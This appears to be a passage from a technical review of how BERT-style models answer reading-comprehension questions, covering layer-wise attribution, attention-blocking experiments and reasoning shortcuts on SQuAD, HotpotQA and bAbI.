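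The norm removes the sign of each value, so a word with the values 3 and −3 has the same norm (4.24) as a word with the values 3 and 3, even though the first word makes no net contribution. A high score therefore means that a word's hidden state strongly affects the output, whether it supports the answer or works against it.

Ramnath and colleagues keep only the five highest-scoring words at each layer. To justify focusing on the top words, they compare layers using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they differ. When they kept only the top two words, the divergence between SQuAD layers ranged from 0.08 to 0.72. When they removed those two and kept the rest, it ranged only from 0.09 to 0.26. They conclude that the top words reflect what a layer does. But keeping two words exaggerates small differences, because two layers with almost equal scores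 for many words can have entirely different top pairs.

### Question words and answer words

In the first layer, 22.9% of the top five words also occur in the question, and 27.0% belong to the answer. By the last layer, the share of question words has fallen to 12.0% and the share of answer words has risen to 34.6%. But the share of question words jumps from 12.3% to 18.9% in the ninth layer (layer 8 in Ramnath and colleagues' numbering, which starts at 0), then drops to 10.2% in the next layer.

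They also fine-tuned a model on DuoRC, a dataset with passages of about 500 words. In this model, the share of question words falls from 17.9% to 6.0% and the share of answer words rises from 35.1% to 44.4%. The overall trend therefore holds for both datasets, but there is no jump at the ninth layer for DuoRC.

Ramnath and colleagues infer that the early layers connect the question with the passage, while the later layers focus on the answer and the words around it. In their example, the question is why the football club Polonia was relegated in 2013. The first three layers give high scores to *Polonia*, *relegated* and *because*, and all six layers they show give high scores to words from the answer, *disastrous financial situation*.

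However, the scores don't show that the connection happens in the early layers, because an attribution at one layer reflects everything the network does from that layer on. If BERT compared the question with the passage only at layer 10, the word *Polonia* in the passage would still get a high score at layer 1, because layer 10 would depend on it. The decline in the scores is more informative, because the hidden state of *Polonia* matters less to the remaining layers if attention has already carried the relevant information from it to the answer tokens.

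The span head partly explains both the rising share of answer words and the separation of the answer in van Aken and colleagues' plots. Close to the output, the hidden states of the answer's own tokens must strongly affect the answer's probability.

The top-five lists also include many words that have no obvious connection to the question. In the last layer, 10.6% of the listed words are punctuation marks and 14.6% are stop words such as *the*, compared with 12.0% that occur in the question. At least 39% of the listed words in that layer are not in the question, in the answer or within five positions of the answer.

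For a multi-hop question, these categories would miss the most interesting word, the bridge entity. In the Emily story, *Emily* is a question word, *cats* is the answer and *Wolves* is close to the answer, but the bridge entity, *wolf* in *Emily is a wolf*, is none of these. A useful measurement would track its score across layers and compare it with the score of *wolf* in *Winona is a wolf*, which differs only in the name and is irrelevant to the question.

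### Why competing numbers score highly

SQuAD's development set has 799 questions that ask "how many" or "how much". Ramnath and colleagues found that, on these questions, the share of the passage's numbers that made the top five rose from 5.6% in the first layer to 15.5% in the last. This puzzled them because a passage often contains several numbers, and one would expect a model to consider them early and then discard the wrong ones. The model still matched the reference answer exactly on 87.35% of these questions, higher than the 80.8% Devlin and colleagues reported for SQuAD as a whole.

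One reason could be that the answer is usually a number itself. Ramnath and colleagues call their measure the ratio of confusing words, but they do not mention excluding the correct answer from it. If a passage has six numbers and only the correct one reaches the top five, the ratio is 16.7%, which is higher than the value in the last layer.

The wrong numbers can also score highly, even when the model is very accurate, because their logits affect the probability of the right one. The probability of the answer *a* is a softmax, so its gradient with respect to the logit of another token *j* is −p_a·p_j. Raising the logit of a plausible wrong answer therefore lowers the probability of *a*, while raising the logit of an implausible word hardly affects it. The norm discards the minus sign, so a plausible wrong answer can get a high score even if the model is about to reject it.

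This fits an example from Ramnath and colleagues in which the question is how many times the Broncos had appeared in the Super Bowl. The answer is *eight*, but *four* and *second* also score highly in the later layers. In their plots, the hidden states of *eight* and *four* stay close together in all 12 layers, and they could not find the layer where BERT distinguishes them. The plots are two-dimensional, so the difference that the span head uses can easily be lost in them.

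### Where the question's own tokens go

The same plots seem to contradict the four phases that van Aken and colleagues describe. In the Broncos example, the question, its answer and the words around the answer are mixed together at the fifth layer. By the later layers, the question has moved away from both the answer and the words around it. In their account, the question moves towards the supporting facts before the answer separates from everything else.

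Both findings could be right if the question moves close to the supporting fact and later moves away. Ramnath and colleagues print plots only for layers 1, 5, 10 and 12, which leaves out most of the third quarter of the network, where VisBERT places the match. Van Aken and colleagues also report that most earlier clusters break up in the last layers. But VisBERT's printed example still shows the question close to its supporting fact at layer 10, where Ramnath and colleagues see the two apart.

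Each side has one printed example, and the methods differ. Ramnath and colleagues use t-SNE, which is designed to keep similar vectors close together but does not reliably preserve larger distances. A gap between two groups in a t-SNE plot is therefore weak evidence that they are far apart in the full space. Measuring the distance between the question and the answer sentence for every question in the development set would be a better test.

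The decline of question words in the top five does not bear on this disagreement, because Ramnath and colleagues score only words in the passage, including those that also appear in the question. Van Aken and colleagues follow the tokens of the question itself, which can behave differently from their copies in the passage.

*How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020) also measures the question's tokens. The method learns to mask as many hidden states as possible while keeping the model's prediction. On a BERT-large model fine-tuned on SQuAD, it keeps more of the question's hidden states than of the passage's, and keeps them into deeper layers. BERT may therefore keep using the question after the matching words in the passage have lost their importance. The network also seems to discard wrong candidates late. In one example, the method keeps a hotel name that is irrelevant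 to the question until somewhere between layers 13 and 16.

The evidence from DeepLIFT, a faster relative of integrated gradients, is much more limited. In a seminar report, *Whatcha lookin' at?*, Arkhangelskaia and Dutta (2019) applied it to a BERT model fine-tuned on SQuAD 2.0, which adds unanswerable questions. They describe a shift from separator tokens to punctuation and then to words related to the question and its answer. They write that they clustered their results, but they show no clusters and only one example, a question about when Beyoncé became popular.

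In that example, *beyonce* has a high score up to layer 4, then none from layer 5 until the last layers, where its score is high again. Arkhangelskaia and Dutta interpret this return as the model checking the answer against the question. That would be a distinct final step, but one question is not enough to establish it. In Ramnath and colleagues' averages, the share of question words stays low in the last three layers.

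### Attention weights as explanations

In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace argued against treating a large attention weight from the answer to a question word as evidence that the two are connected. According to *Multilingual Multi-Aspect Explainability Analyses on Machine Reading Comprehension Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), they showed that completely different attention weights could lead to the same prediction. Their argument is one reason why van Aken and colleagues studied hidden states instead.

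Wiegreffe and Pinter defended attention the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. Finding other weights that lead to the same answer does not show that the actual weights had no effect. The network may also be unable to produce those other weights by itself, in which case they reveal little about how it normally works. But a large weight may still have little effect if the value it multiplies is small or later layers do not use the result.

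In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) found that large attention weights can have little effect. In layers 6 to 10 of pre-trained BERT-base, more than half of all attention went to the separator token. This token occurs twice in a typical input of 128 tokens, so attention spread evenly would give it about 1/64 of the total. Yet from layer 5 onwards, the gradients for this attention were very small, so changing it would hardly alter BERT's word predictions. Clark and colleagues suggest that a head attends to the separator when its usual function does not apply.

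Other heads follow recognisable relations. Clark and colleagues took the word with the largest weight as a head's prediction and found that one head in layer 5 linked a mention to an earlier mention of the same thing with 65% accuracy, compared with 52% for choosing the nearest mention with the same main word. So attention can reflect relations that matter for multi-hop questions, but the size of the weights alone does not show whether the answer depends on those relations.

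Cui and colleagues describe attention as a "conditional explanation" because its usefulness depended on which tokens were involved. They removed the largest attention score, then the second largest, and so on down to the tenth, and correlated each score's rank with the model's exact match after its removal. The correlation was 0.77 for passage tokens that attend to the question and 0.16 for question tokens that attend to the passage. Larger weights therefore tended to matter more in the first group, but size was almost no guide to importance in the second.

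They also note that most work on this dispute had dealt with text classification and that researchers had not reached a consensus. They list Bastings and Filippova (2020) among attention's defenders, though that paper's title asks why anyone should use attention as explanation when saliency methods are available. Saliency methods, such as integrated gradients, do not settle the dispute either, because the choice of baseline and the loss of the sign affect what the scores mean. With either kind of score, it is safer to treat a high value as a prediction that removing the connection will change the output, and then to test that prediction by removing it.

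### Blocking attention in one direction

Passage tokens and question tokens can each attend to tokens of their own type and of the other type, which makes four groups of connections. Cui and colleagues blocked one whole group at a time by setting its attention scores to −10,000 before the softmax, which reduces the attention weights to almost zero.

They did this in every layer of BERT-base, both with a model already fine-tuned normally and with models fine-tuned with the block in place. The table gives exact-match scores on SQuAD, averaged over five runs.

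| Blocked connection | Already fine-tuned | Fine-tuned with the block |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.7 | 80.7 |
| Passage tokens draw on the question | 4.4 | 12.8 |
| Question tokens draw on the passage | 77.5 | 79.9 |
| Passage tokens draw on each other | 6.9 | 34.4 |
| Question tokens draw on each other | 40.5 | 76.4 |

The hidden states of passage tokens must include information from the question. Otherwise, the hidden state of *detention* in the example about school punishments would be nearly the same whatever the question was. The model could then do little more than pick a likely answer for the passage, which would sometimes be right by luck.

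Blocking the opposite direction, so that question tokens cannot draw on the passage, lowers exact match by only 3.2 points, even without further training. This weakens the case that the third phase described by van Aken and colleagues is necessary. If question tokens moved towards a supporting fact because they had taken in information from the passage, the block would prevent that movement, but most correct answers would remain correct. Passage tokens could still move towards the question and form the match that way.

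The table also shows that blocking the connections within the question lowers the original model's score by 40 points, while a model trained with the block scores only about four points lower. The original model relies on these connections, but the retrained model can get most of the same answers without them. A good score after retraining therefore does not show that the original model didn't need the blocked connections.

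*Visualizing attention zones in machine reading comprehension models* (Cui, Zhang and Liu, 2022) reports the results of blocking one layer at a time without retraining. The table below lists them beside the top-five shares from Ramnath and colleagues, with layers numbered from 1 in both.

| Layer | Question words in the top five (%) | Answer words in the top five (%) | Exact match when passage tokens cannot draw on the question |
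|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.9 | 27.0 | 80.8 |
| 2 | 24.4 | 26.1 | 80.9 |
| 3 | 22.4 | 29.9 | 80.1 |
| 4 | 19.6 | 30.4 | 80.0 |
| 5 | 18.3 | 30.1 | 77.9 |
| 6 | 14.7 | 30.8 | 80.9 |
| 7 | 15.3 | 31.3 | 80.8 |
| 8 | 12.3 | 32.4 | 80.9 |
| 9 | 18.9 | 30.8 | 79.6 |
| 10 | 10.2 | 34.6 | 80.3 |
| 11 | 10.6 | 34.3 | 72.2 |
| 12 | 12.0 | 34.6 | 80.9 |

Question words have their highest attribution scores in the early layers, but cutting passage tokens off from the question does the most damage in later ones. It has no visible effect in layer 1 or 2, but lowers performance by 2.8 points in layer 5 and 8.5 points in layer 11. This supports the view that high attributions in the early layers reflect words that later layers will use. Blocking attention within the passage in layer 1, however, reduces exact match to 66.3, the largest loss from any single block.

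Other layers can compensate when one loses access to the question. The 12 single-layer losses in the table add up to about 13 points, but blocking the same connection in all layers at once causes a loss of 76. Layers that have no effect when blocked alone may therefore still contribute, and the experiment cannot show that layer 11 is the only place where the question and passage interact.

The size of the effect at layer 11 is also uncertain. A separate single run gave an exact match of 76.4 there, compared with the five-run average of 72.2. Blocking removes information, but the softmax also redistributes the blocked attention among the remaining tokens. Making all attention in layer 11 uniform did less harm than blocking only the passage's access to the question. Some of the 8.5-point loss may therefore come from attention redirected to the wrong tokens.

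### Keeping question and passage apart in the lower layers

Cao, Trivedi and colleagues (2020), in *DeFormer*, blocked both directions in the lower layers to make question answering faster. If the passage does not depend on the question in these layers, a search service can compute its hidden states once, store them and reuse them for every question. In a network with *n* layers, the lower *k* layers process the question *Q* and the passage *P* separately, and the remaining layers process them together:

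[Q_n; P_n] = L_{k+1:n}([L_{1:k}(Q_0); L_{1:k}(P_0)]),

where L_{i:j} means layers *i* to *j* and the subscripts 0 and *n* mark the input vectors and the last hidden states. The main version of BERT-base has *k* = 9, which leaves three layers for all the interaction.

Cao and colleagues started from the usual pre-trained weights and fine-tuned the split model on SQuAD. Its F1 was 85.8, compared with 88.5 for ordinary BERT-base. They then used distillation, adding two penalties that train the split model to imitate an ordinary fine-tuned BERT. One penalises differences in the output probabilities, and the other penalises differences in the hidden states of the upper layers. With both penalties, F1 rose to 87.1, only 1.4 points below BERT-base, and the model was 3.2 times as fast.

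Without distillation, processing the question and passage separately up to layer 3 in BERT-base, or layer 13 in BERT-large, had a negligible effect on performance. As the split moved higher, performance fell slowly, then sharply in the last layers before the output. Some interaction is therefore necessary, but a few layers near the top are enough for most SQuAD questions.

A measurement on an ordinary fine-tuned BERT had suggested that this would work. Cao and colleagues paired each of 100 paragraphs with five different questions and found that the paragraph's hidden states varied less across the questions in the lower layers than in the upper ones. Because the results are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, they show which layers depend more on the question but not how strongly they depend on it.

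A small average loss can hide a larger one on difficult questions. If the entire 1.4-point loss fell on the 13.6% of SQuAD questions that need more than one sentence, F1 on those questions would drop by about 10 points. Cao and colleagues do not report results for this group.

The split model may also reach its answers differently. Cao and colleagues found that its hidden states were similar to ordinary BERT's in the lower layers but differed significantly in the upper ones. DeFormer shows that BERT-base can learn to answer most SQuAD questions without early interaction, but the tests by Cui and colleagues, which involved no retraining, are better evidence of whether ordinary BERT uses early interaction.

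### Freezing and removing layers

Merchant and colleagues kept the connections between question and passage but froze the input vectors and a varying number of lower layers at their pre-trained values, then fine-tuned the rest on SQuAD. F1 dropped significantly only when three or fewer layers could change. This agrees with their finding that fine-tuning mostly alters the upper layers.

A frozen layer's attention still mixes the question with the passage, and pre-training on pairs of text segments has already taught the layer to process two texts together. The experiment therefore shows that the lower layers do not need to learn anything specific to SQuAD, but not that their mixing is unnecessary. DeFormer tests whether the mixing is needed.

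Merchant and colleagues also removed BERT's upper layers and fine-tuned it to answer from a lower layer. About five layers were enough to nearly match the full model, although they give layer 6 in the figure caption. They take this as a sign that SQuAD requires fairly shallow processing. Three layers were enough for MNLI, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, while parsing a sentence's grammar required more layers than SQuAD.

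Together with DeFormer, this result shows that little can be inferred from the final score about where the question and passage interact. They have to interact within the first five or six layers of the shortened model, but cannot interact until layer 10 of the split model. Both models still score close to ordinary BERT, so training can evidently place the interaction in different parts of the network.

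This also limits what one can conclude from the four phases. If five layers are nearly enough for SQuAD, the phases that van Aken and colleagues see across 12 layers do not each need several layers. The shortened model might pass through the same phases more quickly, or it might skip some of them. Plotting its hidden states would show which, and help distinguish the steps BERT needs from those that appear only when it has extra layers.

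### Two-hop questions

None of these ablations used HotpotQA or bAbI. Merchant and colleagues tested SQuAD and two tasks that do not involve questions, and none of DeFormer's five datasets is multi-hop. The closest result comes from Cui and colleagues, who also fine-tuned BERT on CMRC 2018, a Chinese dataset similar to SQuAD with a separate challenge set of questions that require reasoning over several sentences. Blocking attention produced much the same pattern on these questions as on ordinary ones, except that connections within the question mattered more. Cui and colleagues attribute this to harder questions needing to be understood more deeply, but the challenge questions are also longer, averaging 18 words compared with 15.

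Other researchers working with HotpotQA have separated the facts from one another. *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (2019) describes a BERT model that reads the question with one paragraph at a time, and *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning* (2019) tests older recurrent networks that score each sentence without using the others. These designs test whether a question needs several facts, but they don't show which layers bring the question and the facts together.

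The direction of attention could matter more for two-hop questions than it does for SQuAD. In the Emily story, the question's *Emily* could take in *wolf* from the passage before *cats* draws on *Emily*. This route requires a question token to draw on the passage, which SQuAD models can almost do without. On another route, the passage combines its own facts before it receives any information from the question. The hidden state of *cats* could take in that wolves fear cats and that Emily and Winona are wolves, and then only need to match the name in the question.

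DeFormer would still allow the second route, because the sentences of a passage can exchange information in its lower layers. A split model that did well on bAbI might therefore compute what every animal fears before combining the passage with the question. A person who starts from the question would work in the opposite order. Combining facts in advance is practical for eight short sentences, but much less so for a HotpotQA context, which has hundreds of words and far more possible combinations.

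Blocking the question's access to the passage in a model already fine-tuned on bAbI would test the first route. If accuracy fell sharply on two-hop questions but not on one-hop questions with stories of the same length, the model would probably have been using the question's tokens to carry the intermediate result. The same test would be harder to interpret on the HotpotQA model, which is a BERT-large. Cui and colleagues found that blocking attention in a single layer reduces performance less in large models than in base models, probably because other layers can compensate.

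Recent work on other models suggests that early layers may matter more for multi-hop questions than results on SQuAD imply. *Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It* (2026) reports fine-tuning experiments with MuSiQue, another multi-hop dataset. The experiments used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Adding these weights in the earliest layers tested raised exact match by 11.4 points in Qwen3-8B, 9.4 in OLMo-3-7B and 17.9 in Llama-3.1-8B. Adding them in late layers raised it by 0.4, 0.9 and 10.7 points, respectively.

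In BERT, by contrast, Merchant and colleagues could freeze the lower layers with little drop in performance on SQuAD. The need to chain facts might explain the difference, since a model that finds the bridge entity too late has few layers left to use it. But the other models are much larger, generate text, and let tokens draw only on earlier tokens, so the difference may have nothing to do with the number of hops. The early layers were also chosen using the same development questions on which their results were reported, which may exaggerate their advantage. To avoid comparing different models, one could freeze BERT's lower layers while fine-tuning on HotpotQA, then compare the drop in performance on bridge questions with the drop on questions that need only one paragraph.

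## Answering multi-hop questions without the hops

Comparing bridge questions with one-paragraph questions is useful only if the bridge questions need two paragraphs, and most of HotpotQA's don't. A correct answer is evidence of multi-hop reasoning only if the model could not easily have found it another way. Researchers call these other ways reasoning shortcuts.

### BERT with one paragraph at a time

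One way to find out whether a question needs two paragraphs is to give it to a model that cannot combine them. For *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, Min, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base to read the question with each of HotpotQA's ten paragraphs separately. In each run, the model takes the largest value of every dimension over all the hidden states. A linear layer turns the result into four scores, three for the kind of answer (a span, "yes" or "no") and one, y_empty, for the paragraph having no answer. A span head proposes the span. The model then returns the answer from paragraph

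j = argmin_i y_empty^(i),

the one with the lowest no-answer score. Attention never crosses from one paragraph to another. The ten runs meet only when the model compares ten numbers, so a fact in one paragraph cannot affect how it reads another.

This single-paragraph BERT scores 67.08 F1 in the distractor setting. Two BERT-based multi-hop systems of the time, DFGN + BERT and BERT Plus, score 68.49 and 69.76. Their scores are from the hidden test set and the 67.08 is from the validation set, but the older recurrent baseline scores about the same on both (58.99 and 58.28), so the comparison seems fair.

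The score of 67.08 is also about ten points above the 56.8 that van Aken and colleagues report for their BERT-large with distractors. Their model had fewer distractors and no yes/no questions, so the two scores are not strictly comparable. Still, 56.8 on HotpotQA is not evidence that the model they analysed combined facts from two paragraphs.

In the open setting, where a system must find its paragraphs in all of Wikipedia, single-paragraph BERT scores only 38.40, compared with 48.87 for the best system listed. Much of the loss comes from the search, which looks for words from the question, so the low score does not by itself show that hops matter more in this setting. With 500 retrieved paragraphs, the model scores 39.12. When Min and colleagues added the two original paragraphs to those 500, it scored 53.12. Even with hundreds of distractors, then, a model can answer many of the questions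 from one paragraph.

### Why one paragraph is often enough

One HotpotQA question asks for the former name of the animal whose habitat the Réserve Naturelle Lomako Yokokala was set up to protect. In the intended chain, one paragraph says that the reserve protects bonobos, and another says that the bonobo was formerly called the pygmy chimpanzee. But a model can answer correctly without finding out which animal lives in the reserve, because only one of the ten paragraphs is about an animal. The distractors describe other nature reserves, a national park, several islands and a French commune. The animal paragraph also contains the words "formerly called", which match "former name" in the question.

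The distractors are weak because Yang and colleagues used the question as the search query, and this question has many words about a reserve but does not mention the bonobo. The search therefore returned plausible alternatives to the paragraph about the reserve, but none to the paragraph containing the answer. This is likely to happen with many bridge questions, because they leave out the bridge entity by design.

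Min and colleagues also cut each question to five tokens, starting with the question word, so the bonobo question became "What is the former name". Single-paragraph BERT still scored 52.13 F1 on these fragments, more than three quarters of its score on the full questions.

They then sorted 100 bridge questions by hand, taking the distractors into account, and judged that only 27 needed two hops. Another 35 had weak distractors, as in the bonobo example. In 26, part of the question was redundant regardless of the distractors. For example, a question about which American industrialist founded Kaiser Ventures also describes him as the father of modern American shipbuilding, which is unnecessary because the company has only one founder. Of the rest, 8 were ordinary one-step questions and 4 had faulty or ambiguous answers.

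People can use these shortcuts too. On 200 bridge questions, graduate students in language processing scored 87.37 F1 with all ten paragraphs, while others who did not get the paragraph for the first hop scored 82.06. The second score is higher than expected if 27% of the questions were impossible without both paragraphs. Some readers probably knew the missing fact or guessed correctly between two or three candidates, so even when a question requires two hops, a correct answer does not guarantee that the reader made both.

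Comparison questions are harder to answer from a single paragraph. A set of rules classified 45% of them as always needing both paragraphs, and single-paragraph BERT scored 54.46 F1 on these, about what guessing between two options would give. Another 36% need both paragraphs only in some cases. For example, if the question is whether two things are both magazines and the first is not, the second doesn't matter. Comparisons make up 21% of the development set, so these figures imply that 31% to 38% of HotpotQA requires two paragraphs.

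### Adding a paragraph with a false answer

A better set of distractors would include one that matches the shortcut but gives the wrong answer. In *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, Jiang and Bansal (2019) found a shortcut in 26 of the 50 bridge questions they examined. One question is about the headquarters of the company where the singer Sachin Warrier once worked as a software engineer. The first supporting paragraph names the company, Tata Consultancy Services, and the second places its headquarters in Mumbai. No distractor mentions a headquarters, so a model can find Mumbai by looking for the word "headquarters".

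They made the misleading paragraph by editing a copy of the one that contains the answer. First, they replaced the answer with a word that has a similar vector in GloVe, a set of fixed word vectors, so Mumbai became Delhi. Then they replaced the paragraph's title, which is usually the bridge entity, with the title of a random article, so Tata Consultancy Services became Valencia Street Circuit. If the first supporting paragraph's title appeared in the copy, they replaced that too. Finally, they added a genuine paragraph about Valencia Street Circuit so that a model could not detect the fake by its unfamiliar title.

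The fake describes a company with headquarters in Delhi, but Warrier did not work for it, so Mumbai is still the only correct answer. A reader who starts with Warrier's employer has no reason to choose Delhi. Jiang and Bansal checked 50 of their modified examples and found none in which the fake contradicted the original answer.

The four models tested were recurrent networks, not BERT. The table gives their exact-match scores with and without four fake paragraphs added for each supporting paragraph that contains the answer.

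| Model | Original training, original test | Original training, test with fakes | Training with fakes, original test | Training with fakes, test with fakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 42.32 | 26.67 | 41.55 | 37.65 |
| Baseline, also trained on supporting facts | 43.12 | 34.00 | 45.12 | 44.65 |
| Two-hop network | 47.68 | 34.71 | 45.71 | 40.72 |
| Two-hop network, also trained on supporting facts | 46.41 | 32.30 | 47.08 | 46.87 |

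The baseline loses 15.65 points overall. The loss is closer to 20 points without the comparison questions, which Jiang and Bansal left unchanged. In 96.3% of the new errors, the predicted span included text from a fake paragraph, which is strong evidence that the network had been matching words around the answer. The two-hop network, which can focus on a different part of the question at each step, also loses 13 points, so being able to take two steps does not ensure that a network does so.

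Training on examples with fakes recovers about 11 of the 15.65 points that the baseline lost. With supporting facts as an additional training signal, the gap between the two tests almost disappears. These gains don't necessarily show that the networks learned to follow the chain, because single-paragraph BERT, which cannot combine two paragraphs, also improves with training on misleading distractors. Min and colleagues retrieved 50 Wikipedia paragraphs for each question, and the distractors were the eight that their model rated most likely to contain the answer. F1 fell from 67.08 to 46.84, then rose to 60.10 after training on distractors chosen in the same way. When they also matched the distractors to the original paragraphs by type, such as person, F1 was 40.73 before such training and 58.42 after.

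Jiang and Bansal's fakes are harder to reject because they copy the answer paragraph almost word for word. But random replacement also introduces factual errors. The copy describes a Spanish motor-racing circuit as an Indian technology company and places Delhi in the state of Maharashtra. A model with enough general knowledge could learn to reject such a paragraph without reading anything about Warrier. Training single-paragraph BERT on these fakes would show how much of the recovery is possible without hops.

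### Giving the model the right passages

If a model follows a chain of facts, it should do better when given both passages in the chain than when given only the one with the answer. Wang, Yu and colleagues tested this in *Do Multi-hop Readers Dream of Reasoning Chains?* (2019), using HotpotQA questions other than comparisons. They removed all the distractor passages and fine-tuned BERT separately on several versions of the input, one with only the answer passage and the others with the first-hop passage as well.

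| Input | F1 |
|---|---|
| Answer passage alone | 77.86 |
| Both passages, random order | 75.27 |
| Both passages, first hop first | 79.15 |
| Both passages in order, with co-matching | 80.77 |

Adding the first passage improves BERT's score by only 1.29 points when the passages are in the right order. When the order is random, BERT does worse than with the answer passage alone. Wang and colleagues conclude that existing models make little use of the chain. They added co-matching, a layer on top of BERT that compares the answer passage with the question and with the first passage before choosing a span. Co-matching produced a larger gain, which suggests that the first passage contains useful information that ordinary BERT does not use. Co-matching also raised a recurrent network's F1 from 70.75 to 74.26. That network scored only 70.23 when a second copy of the answer passage replaced the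 first passage, so the extra layer alone does not explain the improvement.

However, one would expect only a small gain even from a model that normally makes both hops. The first hop mainly determines which passage to read next, and Wang and colleagues have already made that choice. In the Emily story, the equivalent input would be the question and the single sentence *Wolves are afraid of cats*. Adding *Emily is a wolf* could hardly improve the answer. The first passage can help only when the answer passage contains several plausible answers.

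The 3.88-point difference between the two orders may reflect the position of the answer more than any use of the chain. In the ordered input, the answer is always in the second passage, and BERT can learn this pattern. In random order, BERT must work out which passage to use, and it was only 87.43% accurate when Wang and colleagues trained it on that task.

### Disconnected reasoning

*Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts* adds a competing answer. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?*, instead separate the supporting facts to see whether the model still finds the answer. They use the term *disconnected reasoning* for cases where a model can reach the answer by processing parts of the context separately and trivially combining the results, even though no part contains all the supporting facts. In their example, the model has to name the country that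 became independent in the year the Cold War began. The supporting facts are that the Cold War began in 1947 and that India became independent in 1947. If no other fact in the context is about a country becoming independent, a model can answer India without using the fact about the Cold War.

For a question with two supporting facts, f_1 and f_2, the test runs the model on the context once without f_1 and once without f_2, then keeps the answer with the higher score. Since neither run included both facts, a correct answer cannot have come from connecting them in the context. With *n* supporting facts, there are 2^(n−1) − 1 ways to divide them into two groups (three ways for three facts), and the test uses the division on which the model does best.

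If S_full is the F1 for a question with the whole context and S_split the F1 from the divided runs, the part of the score that the model can get by disconnected reasoning is the average of

min(S_full, S_split).

Taking the minimum excludes questions that the model answers correctly only when the facts are apart. Trivedi and colleagues attribute the remaining F1 to combining facts.

They applied this to XLNet-Base, a Transformer that can read all ten HotpotQA paragraphs together. It scored 71.9 F1, of which only 17.5 points came from combining facts and it could get the other 54.4 without doing so. Their version of the older recurrent baseline scored 60.2 F1 and got roughly the same number of points from combining facts, so almost all of XLNet's lead could come from better use of separate paragraphs. When the models had to find both the answer and the supporting paragraphs, XLNet led by 14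 points, but only 3 of these came from combining facts.

As a check, they trained another XLNet to read one paragraph at a time. It scored nearly the same on whole and divided contexts, as expected for a model that cannot connect facts. They also fine-tuned the full XLNet on 1% or 5% of the divided examples to adapt it to the altered input, which changed the results only slightly.

Even so, 54.4 is better understood as what XLNet can score without connecting the facts, which isn't necessarily how it answers when it has all of them. The model might use the Cold War fact when it is present, and fall back on the only country that became independent when it is missing. Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge that a model may behave differently on a partial context. They also point out that a model may have learned the missing fact in pre-training, in which case the test would wrongly classify a connected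 answer as disconnected.

After training on divided contexts, XLNet also identified supporting facts, with an F1 of up to 91.2 for paragraphs and up to 75.7 for sentences. A model can thus mark both facts correctly without using one to find the other, which is another reason not to treat a high score on the supporting-fact probe as a sign of multi-hop reasoning.

### Asking about each hop separately

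A person who answers a two-hop question by following the chain should be able to answer its parts. Tang, Ng and Tung (2020), in *Do Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems Know How to Answer the Single-Hop Sub-Questions?*, tested whether this holds for three leading systems, DFGN, DecompRC and CogQA. They split HotpotQA bridge questions in two with a program, then corrected the results by hand until they had 1,000 examples.

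One question asks in what year Guns N' Roses performed a promo for a film starring Arnold Schwarzenegger as a former New York police detective. The first part asks for the film, *End of Days*, and the second asks when the band performed a promo for *End of Days*. A model wrongly names *True Lies* as the film but correctly answers 1999 to both the second part and the full question, since the band's name is enough to find the year.

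CogQA got at least one sub-question wrong for 49.8% of the full questions it answered exactly right, compared with 50.4% for DecompRC and 60.4% for DFGN. Some of these failures come from strict marking, which would count "City of Angels" and "City of Angels (film)" as different answers. When Tang and colleagues also accepted answers that overlap closely with the correct one, the failure rates fell but were still high, at between 38% and 49%.

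The table, based on their counts, shows how often each system answered the full question correctly, depending on which parts it got right under the looser marking.

| Parts answered correctly | DFGN | DecompRC | CogQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 90% | 92% | 90% |
| Only the second | 84% | 90% | 75% |
| Only the first | 50% | 43% | 29% |
| Neither | 41% | 39% | 30% |

If DecompRC can answer the second part of a question, failing the first part has little effect on whether it answers the full question. The effect is moderate for CogQA. Failing the second part has a large effect on all three systems. Systems that often go straight to the final fact would show this pattern, but some of it is unavoidable because the second part has the same answer as the full question and shares much of its wording.

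The failures also don't prove that a system skipped a hop. The systems were trained on long questions, so a short question about a film may be unfamiliar enough to cause an error. A network might also use information about *End of Days* while processing the full question but fail to return its title as an answer. Conversely, a system that answers both parts correctly may still have used a shortcut for the full question. The test does show that a system that answers a multi-hop question correctly cannot always answer its parts.

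### bAbI without the question or the story

Shortcuts in bAbI are different because a simulator generates its stories. In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) measured how well a model can do with only the passage or only the question. To test the passage alone, they replaced each question with a random one but kept the original answer. To test the question alone, they randomised the passage. Their model was a key-value memory network, a pre-BERT design that stores the sentences of the story and looks them up.

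Given only the passage, the network exceeded 50% accuracy on 14 of the 20 tasks. It reached 86% on task 2, which requires two supporting facts, and 60% on task 3, which requires three. Its task 3 score was higher than the 39% it achieved with the correct questions. On task 18, it reached 91% given only the question, compared with 93% given the full input.

SQuAD is much less vulnerable. QANet, a stronger model that Kaushik and Lipton used for this dataset, scored 79.1 F1 with the full input, 14.8 with only the passage and 4.0 with only the question. Its exact match score with only the passage was 10.9. BERT had a similar exact match score, 12.8, when Cui and colleagues fine-tuned it so that passage tokens could not use information from the question.

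On task 15, which includes the story about Emily, the memory network was 100% accurate with the full input, 64% with the passage alone and 34% with the question alone. The passage-only result is surprisingly high, because the right answer depends on whose fear the question is about. In Emily's story, two of the four characters are afraid of cats and two of sheep. If the question is equally likely to be about any of them, a model that ignores it will be right at most half the time on average. In a story where three of the four characters have the same answer, it could reach 75%.

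A model that sees only the passage may not need hops to find the most common answer. Two of the four "afraid of" sentences name sheep, so counting mentions leads to *sheep*, which is right for Gertrude and Jessica. But the network could also have combined the facts about every character and chosen the answer that most of them share. A model can score 64% without the question, but that score doesn't show how it finds its answers.

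The shortcuts that work well on HotpotQA fail when the question is about Emily. Without *Emily is a wolf*, the four "afraid of" sentences leave three possible answers, and neither the expected type of answer nor shared words can decide between them. If *Wolves are afraid of cats* is missing instead, the text doesn't state what wolves fear. A model that divides the facts as in Trivedi and colleagues' test can therefore only guess, unless the simulator's patterns favour one of the three answers.

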